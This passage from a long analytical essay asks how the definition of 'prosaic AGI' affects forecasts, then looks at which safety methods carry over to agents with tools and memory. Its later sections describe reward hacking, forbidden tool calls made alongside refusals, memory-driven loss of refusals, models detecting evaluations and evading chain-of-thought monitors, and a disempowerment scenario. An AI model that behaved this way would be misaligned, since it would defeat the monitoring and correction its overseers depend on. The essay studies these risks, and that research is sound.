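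The transformer market has the most careful definition of the three. A network qualifies if attention performs more than half of the combining of information from different positions in the text. Only the core model matters, so a transformer with a revolutionary method of continual learning would count, even if that method was the missing idea about intelligence. If the public can't find out how the network works, the default is whatever its developers call it in their marketing. The probability on Manifold was 51% at the start of February 2026 and 44% about three weeks later. One or two people can cause a move like that in a small market, so a planner shouldn't treat it as evidence about transformers.

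The definition at the other end of the table, "based on deep learning", covers the approaches favored by nearly all the best-known critics of language models. LeCun's JEPA, for example, is a neural network. If he is right that language models are the wrong approach and builds the first AGI with JEPA, the result would still support the forecasters who answered 95%. A planner can therefore learn almost nothing from their median about whether AGI will resemble a 2026 agent.

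The mean is 10 points below the median, so a minority must have given much lower numbers, which the median alone doesn't show. For example, if five in six forecasters had said 95% and the rest 30%, the median would be 95% and the mean about 84%.

### Three-quarters of researchers, and a headline

In AAAI's survey, 76% answered that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. The survey was part of a study that ran from summer 2024 to spring 2025, and it had 475 respondents. Of these, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% worked in corporate research. About a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America.

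In the survey question, "current AI approaches" covers far more than language models and sounds like the middle definition or a wider one, but "scaling up" allows only more of the same. A researcher who expected AGI to be a 2025 agent with much better memory could honestly answer "unlikely", and so could one who thought the whole field was on the wrong track. The question also doesn't specify a date for "current". OpenAI released its first reasoning model during the study, and some respondents may have counted it as a current approach while others considered it new.

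News coverage changed the wording again. The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, narrows the claim to language models, although the article correctly refers to scaling existing AI systems. People who discuss the figure online sometimes narrow the claim in the same way. TechSpot kept it broader, writing about adding computing power and data to "current AI models", and van der Weij's short LessWrong post kept "current approaches".

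The headline isn't wrong, because anyone who doubts that scaling all current approaches together will produce AGI must also doubt that scaling language models alone will. But it leaves out how broad the doubt is. Someone who reads only the headline could conclude that these researchers doubt language models but have faith in some other existing method, which the survey question doesn't support. If a survey had instead found that 76% of researchers doubted *language models*, it would be wrong to report that as doubt about current AI in general.

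The 76% is the share of researchers who doubted that current approaches would lead to AGI. Another common mistake is to read it as a probability, as if the researchers had given those approaches a 24% chance. How likely they thought this was depends on what they meant by their answers. If the doubters meant 15% on average and everyone else meant 60%, the average probability is about 26%. If the averages were 30% and 80%, it is 42%.

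The 76% figure probably comes from far fewer than 475 people, because respondents could choose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on embodied AI (systems with physical bodies). If a similar share answered the AGI questions, the figure comes from roughly 150 to 260 people. Those who chose the topic may also have had stronger opinions about it than those who didn't.

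Answers to the reasoning questions may show what the doubters think is missing. When asked for the minimum share of symbolic techniques (explicit rules, logic and search) that human-level reasoning requires, 61.8% of those who answered said at least half. This figure is hard to interpret, as are Marcus's claims about Claude Code, because there is no agreed way to measure what percentage of a language model running Python is symbolic.

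### A survey whose answers add up to 182%

One survey offered respondents something like the narrow, middle and wide options, and it used the term "prosaic AGI". Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, all at the US National Intelligence University, describe it in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (2022). They wanted material for scenarios about AI and international security, so they listed 47 conditions that the future might contain, such as an arms race or a slow transition, and asked people to rate how likely each one was and how large an impact it would have.

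They recruited participants from AI companies (including DeepMind and OpenAI), universities, defense and intelligence organizations, alignment forums, and conferences on existential risk. They received 79 sets of likelihood ratings but only 42 sets of impact ratings, which participants found harder to give.

*Definitions for Conditions* contains the wording behind the labels, though its time ranges differ slightly from the published ones, so it may be a different draft. Under "current paradigm", existing machine learning scales up all the way to AGI. This is the option labeled "prosaic AGI", with a link to Christiano's 2016 post. "Current paradigm plus" means that existing methods are on the right track but need additional ones, such as common sense reasoning or genetic algorithms, which improve solutions through random changes and selection. "New paradigm" means that advanced AI needs something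 entirely new, such as a fundamental insight into intelligence, a new architecture or "system two reasoning". The same document offers three options for safety techniques. These are the average ratings:

| Condition | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Current paradigm is enough | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Current paradigm plus additional methods | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| New paradigm | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| Current safety techniques scale | 0.42 | 0.34 |
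| Safety needs new techniques from first principles | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Each system needs custom safety techniques | 0.53 | 0.76 |

The three likelihoods for paradigms add up to 1.82, whereas the probabilities of mutually exclusive options can't total more than 1. Kilian and colleagues knew that some of their conditions overlapped, and some participants complained about it, so they told participants to rate each condition independently. They also described the task as ranking conditions on a scale, which participants found easier to understand than prediction.

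Dividing each rating by the total of 1.82 gives shares of about 27% for the current paradigm, 40% for the current paradigm plus additions, and 33% for a new paradigm. The survey's design doesn't justify treating these shares as probabilities, but they do show how much can depend on where one category goes. Someone who treated them as probabilities would report a 27% chance of prosaic AGI if they followed the survey's label, and 67% if they also counted the additions as prosaic.

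Some respondents may instead have taken "current paradigm plus" to include cases where the additions help but turn out to be unnecessary. The 0.50 would then be part of the 0.72, and widening the definition would add 22 points instead of 40. The written definition counts against this reading because it requires the additional methods to be necessary, but respondents may have forgotten that by question 17. The rating of 0.60 for a new paradigm fits neither reading, since only 0.28 would remain for it.

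None of the three options exactly matches a definition of prosaic AGI. "Current machine learning paradigms" already included reinforcement learning in 2022, so the option labeled "prosaic AGI" is wider than the narrow definition, but it is much narrower than Christiano's definition in the post it links to. He would probably have counted much of "current paradigm plus" as prosaic, and even a new architecture if it only arranged known parts better.

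Putting "system two reasoning" under "new paradigm" is now the most dated of these classifications. The phrase is a psychology term for slow, deliberate thinking rather than quick intuition. Many people would now say that reasoning models do this, or at least imitate it reasonably well. Kilian and colleagues' paper lists a Google model that could explain its reasoning step by step among the milestones of 2022. Someone who rated a new paradigm as likely that year because they thought AGI would have to deliberate might now put the same machine under the middle definition. If a third of the 33% came from people who reasoned this way, reclassifying that third would raise the probability of prosaic AGI from 67% to 78%.

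Respondents gave current safety techniques a somewhat lower probability of scaling (0.42) than the current paradigm (0.50), and they gave their highest safety rating to new techniques developed from first principles. At least some of them must have thought that familiar machine learning could produce AGI that familiar safety methods would not be enough to control. A high probability of prosaic AGI therefore doesn't imply a high probability that today's safety research will still apply.

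### Why splitting a category makes it look more likely

Psychologists have known for decades that the number of categories and the detail in their descriptions affect the probabilities people give, even when everyone agrees on what each category means.

*Support Theory* (1994), by Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler, describes an experiment in which Stanford undergraduates estimated the probability that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a particular cause. The average estimate for natural causes was 58%. Other students estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their average estimates added up to 73%. The average estimate for unnatural causes was 32% as a single category, but the estimates added up to 53% when the category was split into accidents, homicides and other unnatural causes. Together, the separate estimates for natural and unnatural causes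 added up to 126%.

People tend to give a category a higher probability when its parts are listed separately, which is called the unpacking effect. Listing the parts reminds people of possibilities they would have overlooked and makes the familiar ones more vivid. A forecaster might give 20% to "a new idea about intelligence", which is abstract. The same forecaster might give 10% each to continual learning that works, an algorithm copied from the brain, a mathematical theory of reasoning and something nobody has thought of, for a total of 40%.

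The wording of *Definitions for Conditions* may have had this effect. It gives several examples of a new paradigm and several of the current paradigm plus additions, but none of the current paradigm, which received the lowest likelihood of the three. That could be a coincidence, or respondents may have really thought the current paradigm was the least likely. The total of 1.82 doesn't prove unpacking either, because the probabilities of overlapping categories can add up to more than 1.

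Partition dependence is a related problem, and it can occur even when the answers add up to 100%. In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005), Craig Fox and Robert Clemen found that people's probabilities are biased toward an even split across whatever categories the questioner lists. They argue that people start by giving every category the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know. The bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but experts in decision analysis, whose job includes asking others for probabilities, showed it too.

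A simplified version of that account shows what it could do to an estimate of prosaic AGI. Let *b* be the probability someone would give after careful thought, *s* the share of the listed categories that count as prosaic, and *w* the weight of the even split:

stated probability = *w* × *s* + (1 − *w*) × *b*

If *b* is 40% and *w* is 0.3 (an illustrative value), a person given the options "prosaic" and "not prosaic" has an *s* of 50% and says 43%. Splitting "prosaic" into transformers alone and transformers with additions makes two of the three options prosaic, and the answer rises to 48%. Splitting only "not prosaic", into three kinds of breakthrough, lowers the answer to about 36%. The answers span 12 points even though the person's beliefs and the definition of prosaic AGI stay the same.

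Rescaling separate ratings to sum to 100% creates much the same problem by arithmetic. Suppose Kilian and colleagues had split "current paradigm plus" into two conditions, such as added reasoning methods and added learning methods, and respondents had rated each at 0.72. The ratings would have totaled 2.54, and the combined share for the current paradigm with all its additions would have risen from 67% to 76%. When people give ratings near the middle of the scale, the rescaled shares depend heavily on how many conditions the survey lists.

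The four-way Manifold market could have this problem too. Three of its four options involve some kind of large foundation model, so an even split would give foundation models 75%. The actual total was 62%, so traders didn't just divide their money equally, but the list of options may still have influenced them.

### Different words or different people?

In a 2023 survey by AI Impacts, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, and a 50% chance that machines would be able to take over every *occupation* by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and the second date should be no later than the first. AI Impacts randomly assigned researchers to the two versions of the question, so differences between the groups are unlikely to explain the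 69-year gap.

A 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute found an even bigger effect by varying only the format of the answer. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered with a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples of rare events, such as a lightning strike. People are especially bad at expressing tiny probabilities, so the effects for prosaic AGI are likely to be smaller.

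Most of the numbers on prosaic AGI don't come from experiments like these, so differences between them can reflect the wording of the question, the people asked, or both. Suppose the average AAAI respondent would have given 25% to scaling current approaches, 60 points below the mean of about 85% on Barnett's question. If the same respondents would have given 85% to an AGI based on deep learning, the whole gap comes from the wording. If Metaculus forecasters would have given 85% to scaling current approaches, the whole gap comes from who was asked. The published figures are compatible with either explanation.

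The wording probably accounts for much of the difference. "Scaling up" refers to methods that are sufficient alone, while "based on" requires only that deep learning be the foundation, and many people who reject the first claim accept the second. But the groups probably also differ. Most of those who answered AAAI's reasoning questions thought human-level reasoning has to be at least half symbolic, and a researcher with that view may not agree that such a system would be based on deep learning. People who forecast AGI as a hobby chose the subject themselves, and they may be more optimistic about current methods than academics who research something else.

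Ratings within a single survey can also depend on who answers. Kilian and colleagues found that respondents with only basic knowledge of AI safety gave widely scattered and more extreme ratings, while intermediate and expert respondents stayed closer to the average. A different mix of expertise could have changed the ratings of 0.50, 0.72 and 0.60, even with the same questions.

Only two comparisons hold the group fixed. Allowing breakthroughs adds 50 points in the four-way market, and including additional methods adds 22 or 40 points in the Kilian survey, depending on how one reads the ratings. Neither is a good measurement, because the market has nine traders and the survey's categories overlap. A better survey would fix a date for "known methods", define AGI, and randomly assign each respondent one of the three definitions. Any gap between the three groups larger than chance would then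 come from the definition.

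## Which current safety work still applies when the system has more parts

Carry-over is the share of a research result's value that remains when AGI has a given design. The higher it is for a prosaic AGI, the more today's research will help align one. Carry-over can be low even if the AGI is made entirely of familiar parts, as respondents in the Kilian survey seem to have thought.

Christiano argued in 2016 that much of the alignment work of the time should carry over to later systems, because it depended only weakly on the details people would learn while building prosaic AGI, such as the network's architecture and how it is optimized. Even if AGI turned out not to be prosaic, he expected its builders to reuse many of the same techniques, so researchers would have to solve the problems those techniques cause either way. He also thought working with a concrete, existing model was one of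 the best ways to make progress, even for someone certain that a qualitative change was coming.

But Christiano was writing about proposals that nobody could implement yet, and he expected that the details might become critical later. His own plan, iterated amplification, hardly depends on the architecture, but most current safety work is much more specific. It produces things like a model that refuses certain requests or a monitor for a certain kind of text, and these can stop working when a developer adds a part to the system.

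### Training on human preferences

In preference training, people compare two answers to the same prompt. From many such comparisons, developers train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score *r*. The usual formula for the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is:

*P*(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

If answer A scores one point higher than answer B, people should prefer A about 73% of the time. If it scores two points higher, they should prefer it about 88% of the time. Reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to give high-scoring answers.

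If the training examples are mostly chat, developers are assuming that good behavior will continue when they put the model in a scaffold and give it tools. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) calls this assumption training-scaffold generalization. It argues that researchers have neglected this assumption and focused instead on the assumption that good behavior in training situations extends to real ones.

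MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found a clear failure of this kind in November 2025. They applied standard preference training, with chat-like prompts, to a model that had become misaligned by learning to cheat on its training tasks. The model then behaved well in chat evaluations but still misbehaved in agentic tasks, so a developer who ran only the chat evaluations would have concluded that the training had worked. Hubinger, also at Anthropic, wrote in the 2025 post *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that misalignment of this kind has come out of real production training environments.

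A model can even refuse a request in its text while making the forbidden tool call in the same response. *Mind the GAP* (2026) counted 219 such cases across six models, even when their instructions stressed safety. When the instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 made the forbidden call in 211 of its 266 refusals (79%). *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) compared chat answers with tool calls on 2,304 prompts and found that models made the tool call for up to 66% of the requests they had refused in chat.

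Text-only training sometimes carries over to tool use. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) trained models to refuse harmful requests in plain text, with no tool calls in the training data, and then measured how often the models let a harmful request through to a tool. The rate fell by 19.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 54.8 for Hermes-3 and 61.5 for Mistral-Nemo-12B. However, the researchers trained each model only once, and the same recipe didn't transfer cleanly to every model they tried. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) reports that training on beneficial traits improved behavior more broadly, across different subjects, evaluations and adversarial prompts.

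Developers can probably close much of this gap by including tool use in the training. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra says the model handles harmful requests in agentic settings more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol did. That is the company's own assessment, but training directly on the problem very likely helps. Preference training needs only outputs that somebody can judge, so it doesn't depend on a transformer.

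### What memory does to trained behavior

Preference training also relies on the system continuing to behave as it did when training ended. A system with persistent memory may behave differently later, even if its weights stay the same.

*LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (Herd, 2025) compares an agent without memory to a person who can't form new memories, whom few employers would hire for complex work. Herd therefore expects companies to add memory, and argues that it can change an agent's values in practice. For example, an agent trained to be helpful and harmless to people might conclude that AI agents are a kind of person, and save that conclusion. It would then apply the same rule to AI agents too. Developers can't easily block such conclusions, because the agent uses the same memory to store useful ones, such as which folder a report belongs in.

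Experiments have so far found a cruder effect. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on seven models. The agents saved experience from harmless tasks and were then given harmful ones. At each step, they could see the three most relevant items from memory. On BrowserART, a benchmark of harmful browser tasks, the share of tasks the agents carried out rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The share rose for every model on all three benchmarks.

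Longer prompts don't explain the increase. When agents kept adding to their memory as they worked, GPT-4o's rate was 51%, but it was 38% when the researchers replaced the saved experience with extra instructions of the same length. The saved items described how to get things done but rarely when to stop, because the tasks were harmless. The bug-fixing agent's memory file would probably have the same bias after a month of successful repairs.

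Loss of caution doesn't explain all of the increase, though. In simulated household tasks, Zhao and colleagues attributed 39% of Claude's changes from safe to unsafe behavior mainly to saved experience that corrected its output format. Formatting problems had previously kept the agent from finishing those tasks. When agents could also save their refusals, they did less harm but refused more harmless requests.

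In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) found a much larger drop in refusals. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B initially refused 99.4% of harmful coding requests. After it had summarized strategies from three rounds of ordinary software repairs, it refused only 54.4%. It successfully carried out 20.6% of the requests, up from 0.6%, and neither refused nor succeeded on the remaining 25%.

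Training that changes the weights can also erode safe behavior. Shao and colleagues tested models that had trained themselves on tasks they generated, and all of them became less safe. One agent that operated a computer stopped refusing harmful instructions and stopped avoiding phishing sites. *SafeAnchor* (2026) cites research in which as few as 100 adversarial examples undid extensive safety training, and argues that repeated updates compound the damage. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) points out that the usual remedies for catastrophic forgetting protect a model's skills at particular tasks instead of its alignment, so they may not help. A developer could try mixing examples of past refusals into every update.

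These experiments show agents picking up a habit of carrying on with the task. None shows an agent reasoning its way to new values, which is what worries Herd most. An agent with memory still has a language model at its center, so he expects preference training, interpretability and behavioral tests to remain relevant, but he thinks they won't be enough.

### Interpretability

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a network is doing from its internal numbers. One common method looks for a direction associated with refusal. Researchers record the list of numbers in one layer for many harmful requests and many harmless ones, average each group, and subtract:

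*d* = average for harmful requests − average for harmless requests

To score a new request, researchers multiply each number the layer produces for it by the matching number in *d* and add up the results. Suppose a layer had only two numbers, with averages of (3, 1) for harmful requests and (1, 2) for harmless ones. Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one would give a *d* of (2, −1). A request that produced (4, 1) would score 7 and look harmful, while one that produced (1, 3) would score −1. The direction *d* is useful if harmful requests nearly always score higher than harmless ones.

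A direction found in chat may work less well in an agent. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) reports that adding an agent's instructions and tool specifications to the prompt made the models less safe and weakened their internal separation between harmful and harmless requests. *Behavior Beyond Text* found that the signal behind chat refusals was weaker in four of five models when the models were choosing an action. Restoring the signal prevented only a minority of the unsafe tool calls in four of the five, and mostly by making the model skip the call.

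The method carries over better than the particular direction researchers found in chat, because they can repeat the method with agent prompts. With continual learning, they would have to repeat it often, since a measured direction might be wrong within days. A change of architecture would affect some methods more than others. Averaging a layer's activations works on almost any neural network, but tracing attention requires a network that has it. Zhao and colleagues used an attention-tracing method to follow how saved experience influenced an agent's output, so interpretability can cover a memory file once its contents are in the prompt.

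In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger is optimistic about interpretability. He argues that a more capable model can get better at pretending to be aligned in tests, but won't clearly get better at not thinking about the pretense. Reading a model's internals therefore needn't get harder as models improve. The argument assumes the relevant thinking happens inside the model.

Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company, questioned that assumption in a written debate with Christiano in December 2022. He expected companies to give models external workspaces, such as notes on the internet. Information would then move out of the weights, and interpretability tools designed to find everything there would miss it. Christiano replied that models already stored long-term information by writing and reading text, which people can supervise directly. He thought there could be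 a problem if training optimized the storage along with the network, because the notes might become as hard to understand as the network's middle layers. Alfour thought this could happen even without such training, because a system might store information one way during training and find a better way in use without anyone noticing. Christiano asked for a concrete example, but they moved on before Alfour gave one.

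So far, memory files mostly fit Christiano's description. Anyone can open the bug-fixing agent's file and read the line about date arithmetic. But the experiments with harmless experience show that someone who can read a note can't always predict its effect.

### Reading a model's written reasoning

An automated monitor can read the steps a reasoning model writes before answering and flag signs that the model intends to misbehave. Models have sometimes written things like "Let's hack" before exploiting flaws in their tasks.

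*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why this text is informative. In a single pass through a transformer, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. To get a result from a late layer back to an early one, the model has to write it as a token and process that token on the next pass. A network with 100 layers can therefore do only about 100 steps in a row without writing anything. If a problem takes 1,000 steps that each depend on the one before, some intermediate results have to appear in the text. The text is usually readable because pretraining on human writing teaches the model to use words in their ordinary sense.

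On easier tasks, a model may think out loud from habit, but it could also do the reasoning internally and write something harmless. Monitoring is most useful if the worst misbehavior, such as sabotaging research without getting caught, requires a lot of planning. Korbak and colleagues think this is likely for many severe risks but say it remains an open question.

They also describe several ways developers could lose this source of information. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers gives a model no incentive to keep its reasoning readable, so with enough of this training the reasoning may drift from ordinary English. Developers might also score the reasoning itself, for example to make it shorter or less offensive, which can make it a less accurate record of how the model reached its answer. Even training that scores only final answers can affect the reasoning, because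 the same weights produce both. Finally, a model that reasons in hidden vectors might not need to write down any of its thoughts.

Of these changes, only reasoning in hidden vectors would take a system outside the middle definition. The others would not, so an AGI could be prosaic under that definition and still have reasoning that nobody can read.

Monitoring can also fail when the model needs its written reasoning. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) define four levels of necessity instead of treating it as a yes-or-no question. They tested the lowest three on hard prediction tasks and found monitoring failures at each. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) treats monitoring as dependent on five conditions that must all hold. As an illustration, if each had an independent 90% chance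 of holding, all five would hold 59% of the time.

In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. Overall, Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions, and OpenAI found no evidence of reasoning hidden inside innocent-looking text. OpenAI still takes the trend seriously and says the field needs ways to audit alignment without relying on written reasoning.

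That same month Fortune (2026) covered reports that Astra uses looped transformers, which run the same layers more than once before producing a token. By Korbak's argument, a 100-layer network that loops four times could do about 400 steps in a row without writing anything. Several experts told Fortune they were alarmed mainly because other companies might copy the technique and extend it until a model's reasoning was completely opaque. They did not claim that loops had necessarily made Astra harder to monitor. A looped transformer is arguably still a transformer, so even the narrow definition doesn't clearly exclude it.

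### Behavioral testing

Behavioral testing means putting a system in a situation and recording what it does. Testers don't need to know what is inside, so the method works as well on a recurrent network as on a transformer. But it assumes that they are testing the same system people will use, and that the system behaves the same way outside tests.

A new scaffold can break the first assumption. The choice of scaffold changed Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 by dozens of points, and it could plausibly make a large difference to safety too. As *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* argues, a bare model's answers about what it would do are poor evidence of what an agent built on it will do.

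Memory causes a slower version of the same problem. Zhao and colleagues retested their household agents every 20 steps as the memory grew, and found a decline in safety that a test on the day of release would have missed. The agents carried out more harmful tasks early on, and none returned to its original level of safety. In runs of more than 800 steps, safety continued to decline.

Testers can fill the agent's memory first and then run the test. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a record of past actions and the feedback on them. In more than 60% of cases, leading models chose an action that had earned good feedback before but was bad for the user or the business. One medical agent told a user with a gunshot wound to try deep breathing. The researchers wrote these memories by hand, so the result shows how much damage a misleading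 memory can do, but not how often agents will build up such memories by themselves.

The second assumption is also getting weaker. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* points to signs that models are getting better at telling when they are being evaluated, and recommends testing them on real internal work. OpenAI ran a similar test on Astra, using a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior as Sol. Hubinger expects that models will eventually recognize even these tests, because the data comes from the past and differs systematically from what models will see in use.

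### AI-assisted oversight

People can't check every step of an agent that works for days, and they may not understand the work of a system much more capable than they are. AI-assisted oversight uses other models, or other copies of the same model, to help people judge that work. According to *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, people in late 2025 could still understand what models were doing by reading the record, and help from AI mainly saved time. The method therefore has very little track record with work that people can't understand, which is the work it is meant to help them judge.

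In the 2022 debate, Christiano described a simple setup in which a single network has two roles. As a planner it proposes actions, and as a supervisor it answers questions about what those actions would do. A person uses the supervisor's answers to decide the planner's reward, and training also rewards the supervisor for accurate answers. Both roles share the same internals and receive the same data, so if the planner has information that a plan is dangerous, the supervisor should be able to report it. Likewise, if the planner proposes to use a tool such as a calculator for something risky, the supervisor can help the person recognize the risk and lower the planner's reward. If the planner goes ahead, both roles receive the result.

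This design doesn't depend on any particular architecture, but it requires the important knowledge to be somewhere the supervisor can reach. Alfour expected this to stop being true as the network relied more on tools, notes and other programs. He thought more of the decision-making would happen in the larger system, until the knowledge in the network itself hardly mattered.

Christiano replied that the same could be said of people, who have handed much of their thinking to writing and calculators without an obvious catastrophe. He also expected that by the time this problem became severe, AI systems would be better than people at handling it. But he accepted that a network with a workspace as simple as pencil and paper could think in ways the network alone could not, and that the combination could disempower humanity without internally representing that fact. He broadly agreed that preference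 training, adversarial training and interpretability wouldn't help with the risks Alfour described.

This seriously limits the optimistic case from 2016. An AGI that meets the middle definition could still have the problem Alfour described. The memory experiments don't settle who was right, because none of those agents had a workspace nearly as complex as the ones he had in mind.

### Which work is worth most under a wider definition

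Whether current safety work still applies also depends on how heavily developers use a familiar method. Early in 2024, Hubinger estimated a 5–10% chance that scaling up pretraining alone would cause a catastrophic alignment problem, and he has since lowered this to 1–5%. His highest estimate was 20–25%, for heavy reinforcement learning on long tasks that involve influencing the world, such as running a company, where gaining money and power helps a model score well. In late 2025 he thought companies had done little such training. Someone could therefore understand today's agents very well and still be wrong about an AGI made from the same parts.

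The last column of this table is a rough judgment based on the evidence so far.

| Safety work | What it assumes | What strains it most | Carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference training | Good behavior in rated examples continues in use | Tools, memory, continual learning | High for the method, uncertain for the trained behavior |
| Interpretability | The relevant information is inside the network | Agent prompts, external workspaces, continual learning | Fairly high for general methods, low for particular findings |
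| Reading written reasoning | Hard reasoning has to pass through readable text | Reasoning in hidden vectors, heavy reinforcement learning | Low if either is present |
| Behavioral testing | The tested system is the one people will use | New scaffolds, growing memory | High for the method, low for old scores |
| AI-assisted oversight | The supervisor can find out what the system knows | External workspaces | Possibly high, but barely tested |

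Behavioral testing is the safest choice for a planner who expects AGI to be prosaic only in the wide sense, because the same kind of test works on almost any design. Model organisms, which are models trained to have a known flaw, are also useful across designs. Researchers use them to check whether a method detects or fixes the flaw, and can build one with a memory file or a looped network as easily as with a plain transformer. Monitoring written reasoning depends most on a particular design, but it is still worth pursuing because it works on many current systems and research on it could persuade companies to keep reasoning readable.

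Much of the loss in applicability occurs between the narrow and middle definitions. Results from chat experiments transfer poorly to agents with tools and memory, which already exist. Planners can reduce this loss without predicting which design will lead to AGI, by funding researchers to repeat their experiments with tools and memory added. For the bug-fixing agent, that would mean training it on tool calls as well as chat, and testing it again after it has kept notes for a month.

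## What the definition implies for agent foundations research

People often value agent foundations research less the more likely they think prosaic AGI is. For example, *Thoughts on the Feasibility of Prosaic AGI Alignment?*, a question posted on LessWrong in the GPT-3 years, describes the likelihood of prosaic AGI as unfortunate because most approaches to alignment, such as MIRI's, supposedly aren't relevant to it. *Conceptual issues in AI safety* (2018) makes the more careful claim that bets on present-day safety work should reflect how strong the current paradigm seems.

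That careful claim is hard to dispute, but no conclusion about theory follows from it without the further premise that theory would be more useful for aligning a non-prosaic AGI than a prosaic one. Cottier and Shah's two routes to foundational research already separate the engineering forecast of whether AGI will be prosaic from the question of whether aligning it requires a deeper theory of agency. For both kinds of AGI, some people think alignment requires such a theory and others think it doesn't.

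### Four combinations

| | Aligning it takes a deeper theory of agency | Aligning it may not take one |
|---|---|---|
| AGI will probably be prosaic | Nate Soares, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Richard Ngo | Adrià Garriga-Alonso, and Paul Christiano with reservations |
| AGI will probably need a new idea | Vanessa Kosoy | Steven Byrnes |

Some of these placements are approximate. In 2016 Christiano put the probability of prosaic AGI at only "more than 10%", and he claimed only that nobody had shown that aligning it without deeper theory would fail. Garriga-Alonso is much more confident that current strategies are enough.

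Kosoy, who develops a mathematical theory of learning agents, thinks people have several key algorithmic properties that current AI lacks, and that reproducing them will probably take qualitative advances. She also thinks researchers who understood how agents work could design one with a goal they know how to specify. The common inference holds in her case. Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute, also expects a new kind of AI, but he works on aligning one particular design. His place in the right-hand column doesn't mean he expects alignment to be easy.

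The engineering forecast depends partly on the theory. If agent foundations succeeds and a company builds AGI from the resulting principles, that AGI would contain a new idea about intelligence, so it wouldn't be prosaic even under the wide definition. A planner who funds theory to get a better design therefore hopes to make prosaic AGI a little less likely. Ngo instead wants theory to help us understand the neural networks that companies are building anyway, and if that succeeds, AGI could still be prosaic.

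### Soares and Yudkowsky on AGI that nobody understands

MIRI's researchers wanted a procedure for intelligence in general that was as clear as the minimax algorithm is for chess. A simple chess program that uses minimax considers each of its moves, assumes the opponent will give the most damaging reply, and picks the move whose worst result is least bad. Anyone who knows the algorithm can explain why the program moved its knight, because a careful person could have reasoned the same way. A trained network comes with no such explanation, and without one the researchers found it hard to see what could justify confidence that an AI was aligned.

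Soares (2023) makes the same demand in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*. He writes that AI researchers once tried to develop a working theory of cognition, failed, and moved on to training enormous networks. He expects that researchers will keep learning little about how AI systems work if they take the fastest path to more powerful ones. This is close to forecasting prosaic AGI in Ngo's sense, which can be built without a better understanding of intelligence. But Soares considers the prospects for aligning AI that is smarter than people "quite dim" without a "science of artificial minds".

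Soares's main reason is that training doesn't give a mind the goal its trainers select for. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but they ended up with preferences such as liking ice cream frozen but not melted. He expects an AI to care about similarly odd correlates of its training signal. This would be hard to notice while the AI was weak, since it would mostly act the same way whether it was pursuing the correlates or the signal.

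Soares then describes three obstacles. First, anyone who understands a network well enough to direct it will also see where it is inefficient, so he guesses that big gains in capability will arrive before big gains in alignment. Second, regulators will struggle to recognize a real solution when one company reports that its AI rarely says bad words and another reports that its AI can't yet deceive people in tests, because there is no mature theory to judge these claims against. Third, whatever theory people rely on has to work the first time an AI could seize power. Soares compares tests done before that point to making a future dictator, Bob, the pretend dictator of a town whose residents can still beat him up, where his good behavior is weak evidence about what he'll do with an army.

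Soares thinks alignment needs theory, but he doubts that more theory is the best thing to fund. He no longer thinks it feasible to finish alignment before dangerous capabilities arrive, barring uncharacteristically impressive theoretical triumphs. He would rather stop development entirely and find another route to a good future, such as uploading human minds to computers. His fallback is to make AI a science again, which would require some way to keep the new science from causing a catastrophe first.

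Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, shares the pessimism. The argument of his 2025 book with Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, applies to any superintelligence built with something like current techniques and understanding.

A commenter on Soares's essay found it odd to say that AI became less scientific once there were working systems to study, and offered the Wright brothers as a counterexample. The brothers tested gliders, discovered that much of the published aerodynamics was wrong, and collected their own data. They solved steering once they had a glider good enough to steer. The example shows how much a theory can gain from a working machine. But the Wrights could build another glider after a crash, and Soares's third obstacle is about a test that people may not get to repeat.

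### Christiano's replies

Much of Christiano's 2016 reply to MIRI's position still applies. He argued that nobody should be confident that prosaic AGI can't be aligned. A claim that a problem can't be solved covers every possible method, including those nobody has thought of, much as a claim that a computer system can't be hacked covers every possible attack. He thought the arguments for infeasibility were nowhere near rigorous enough to be compelling.

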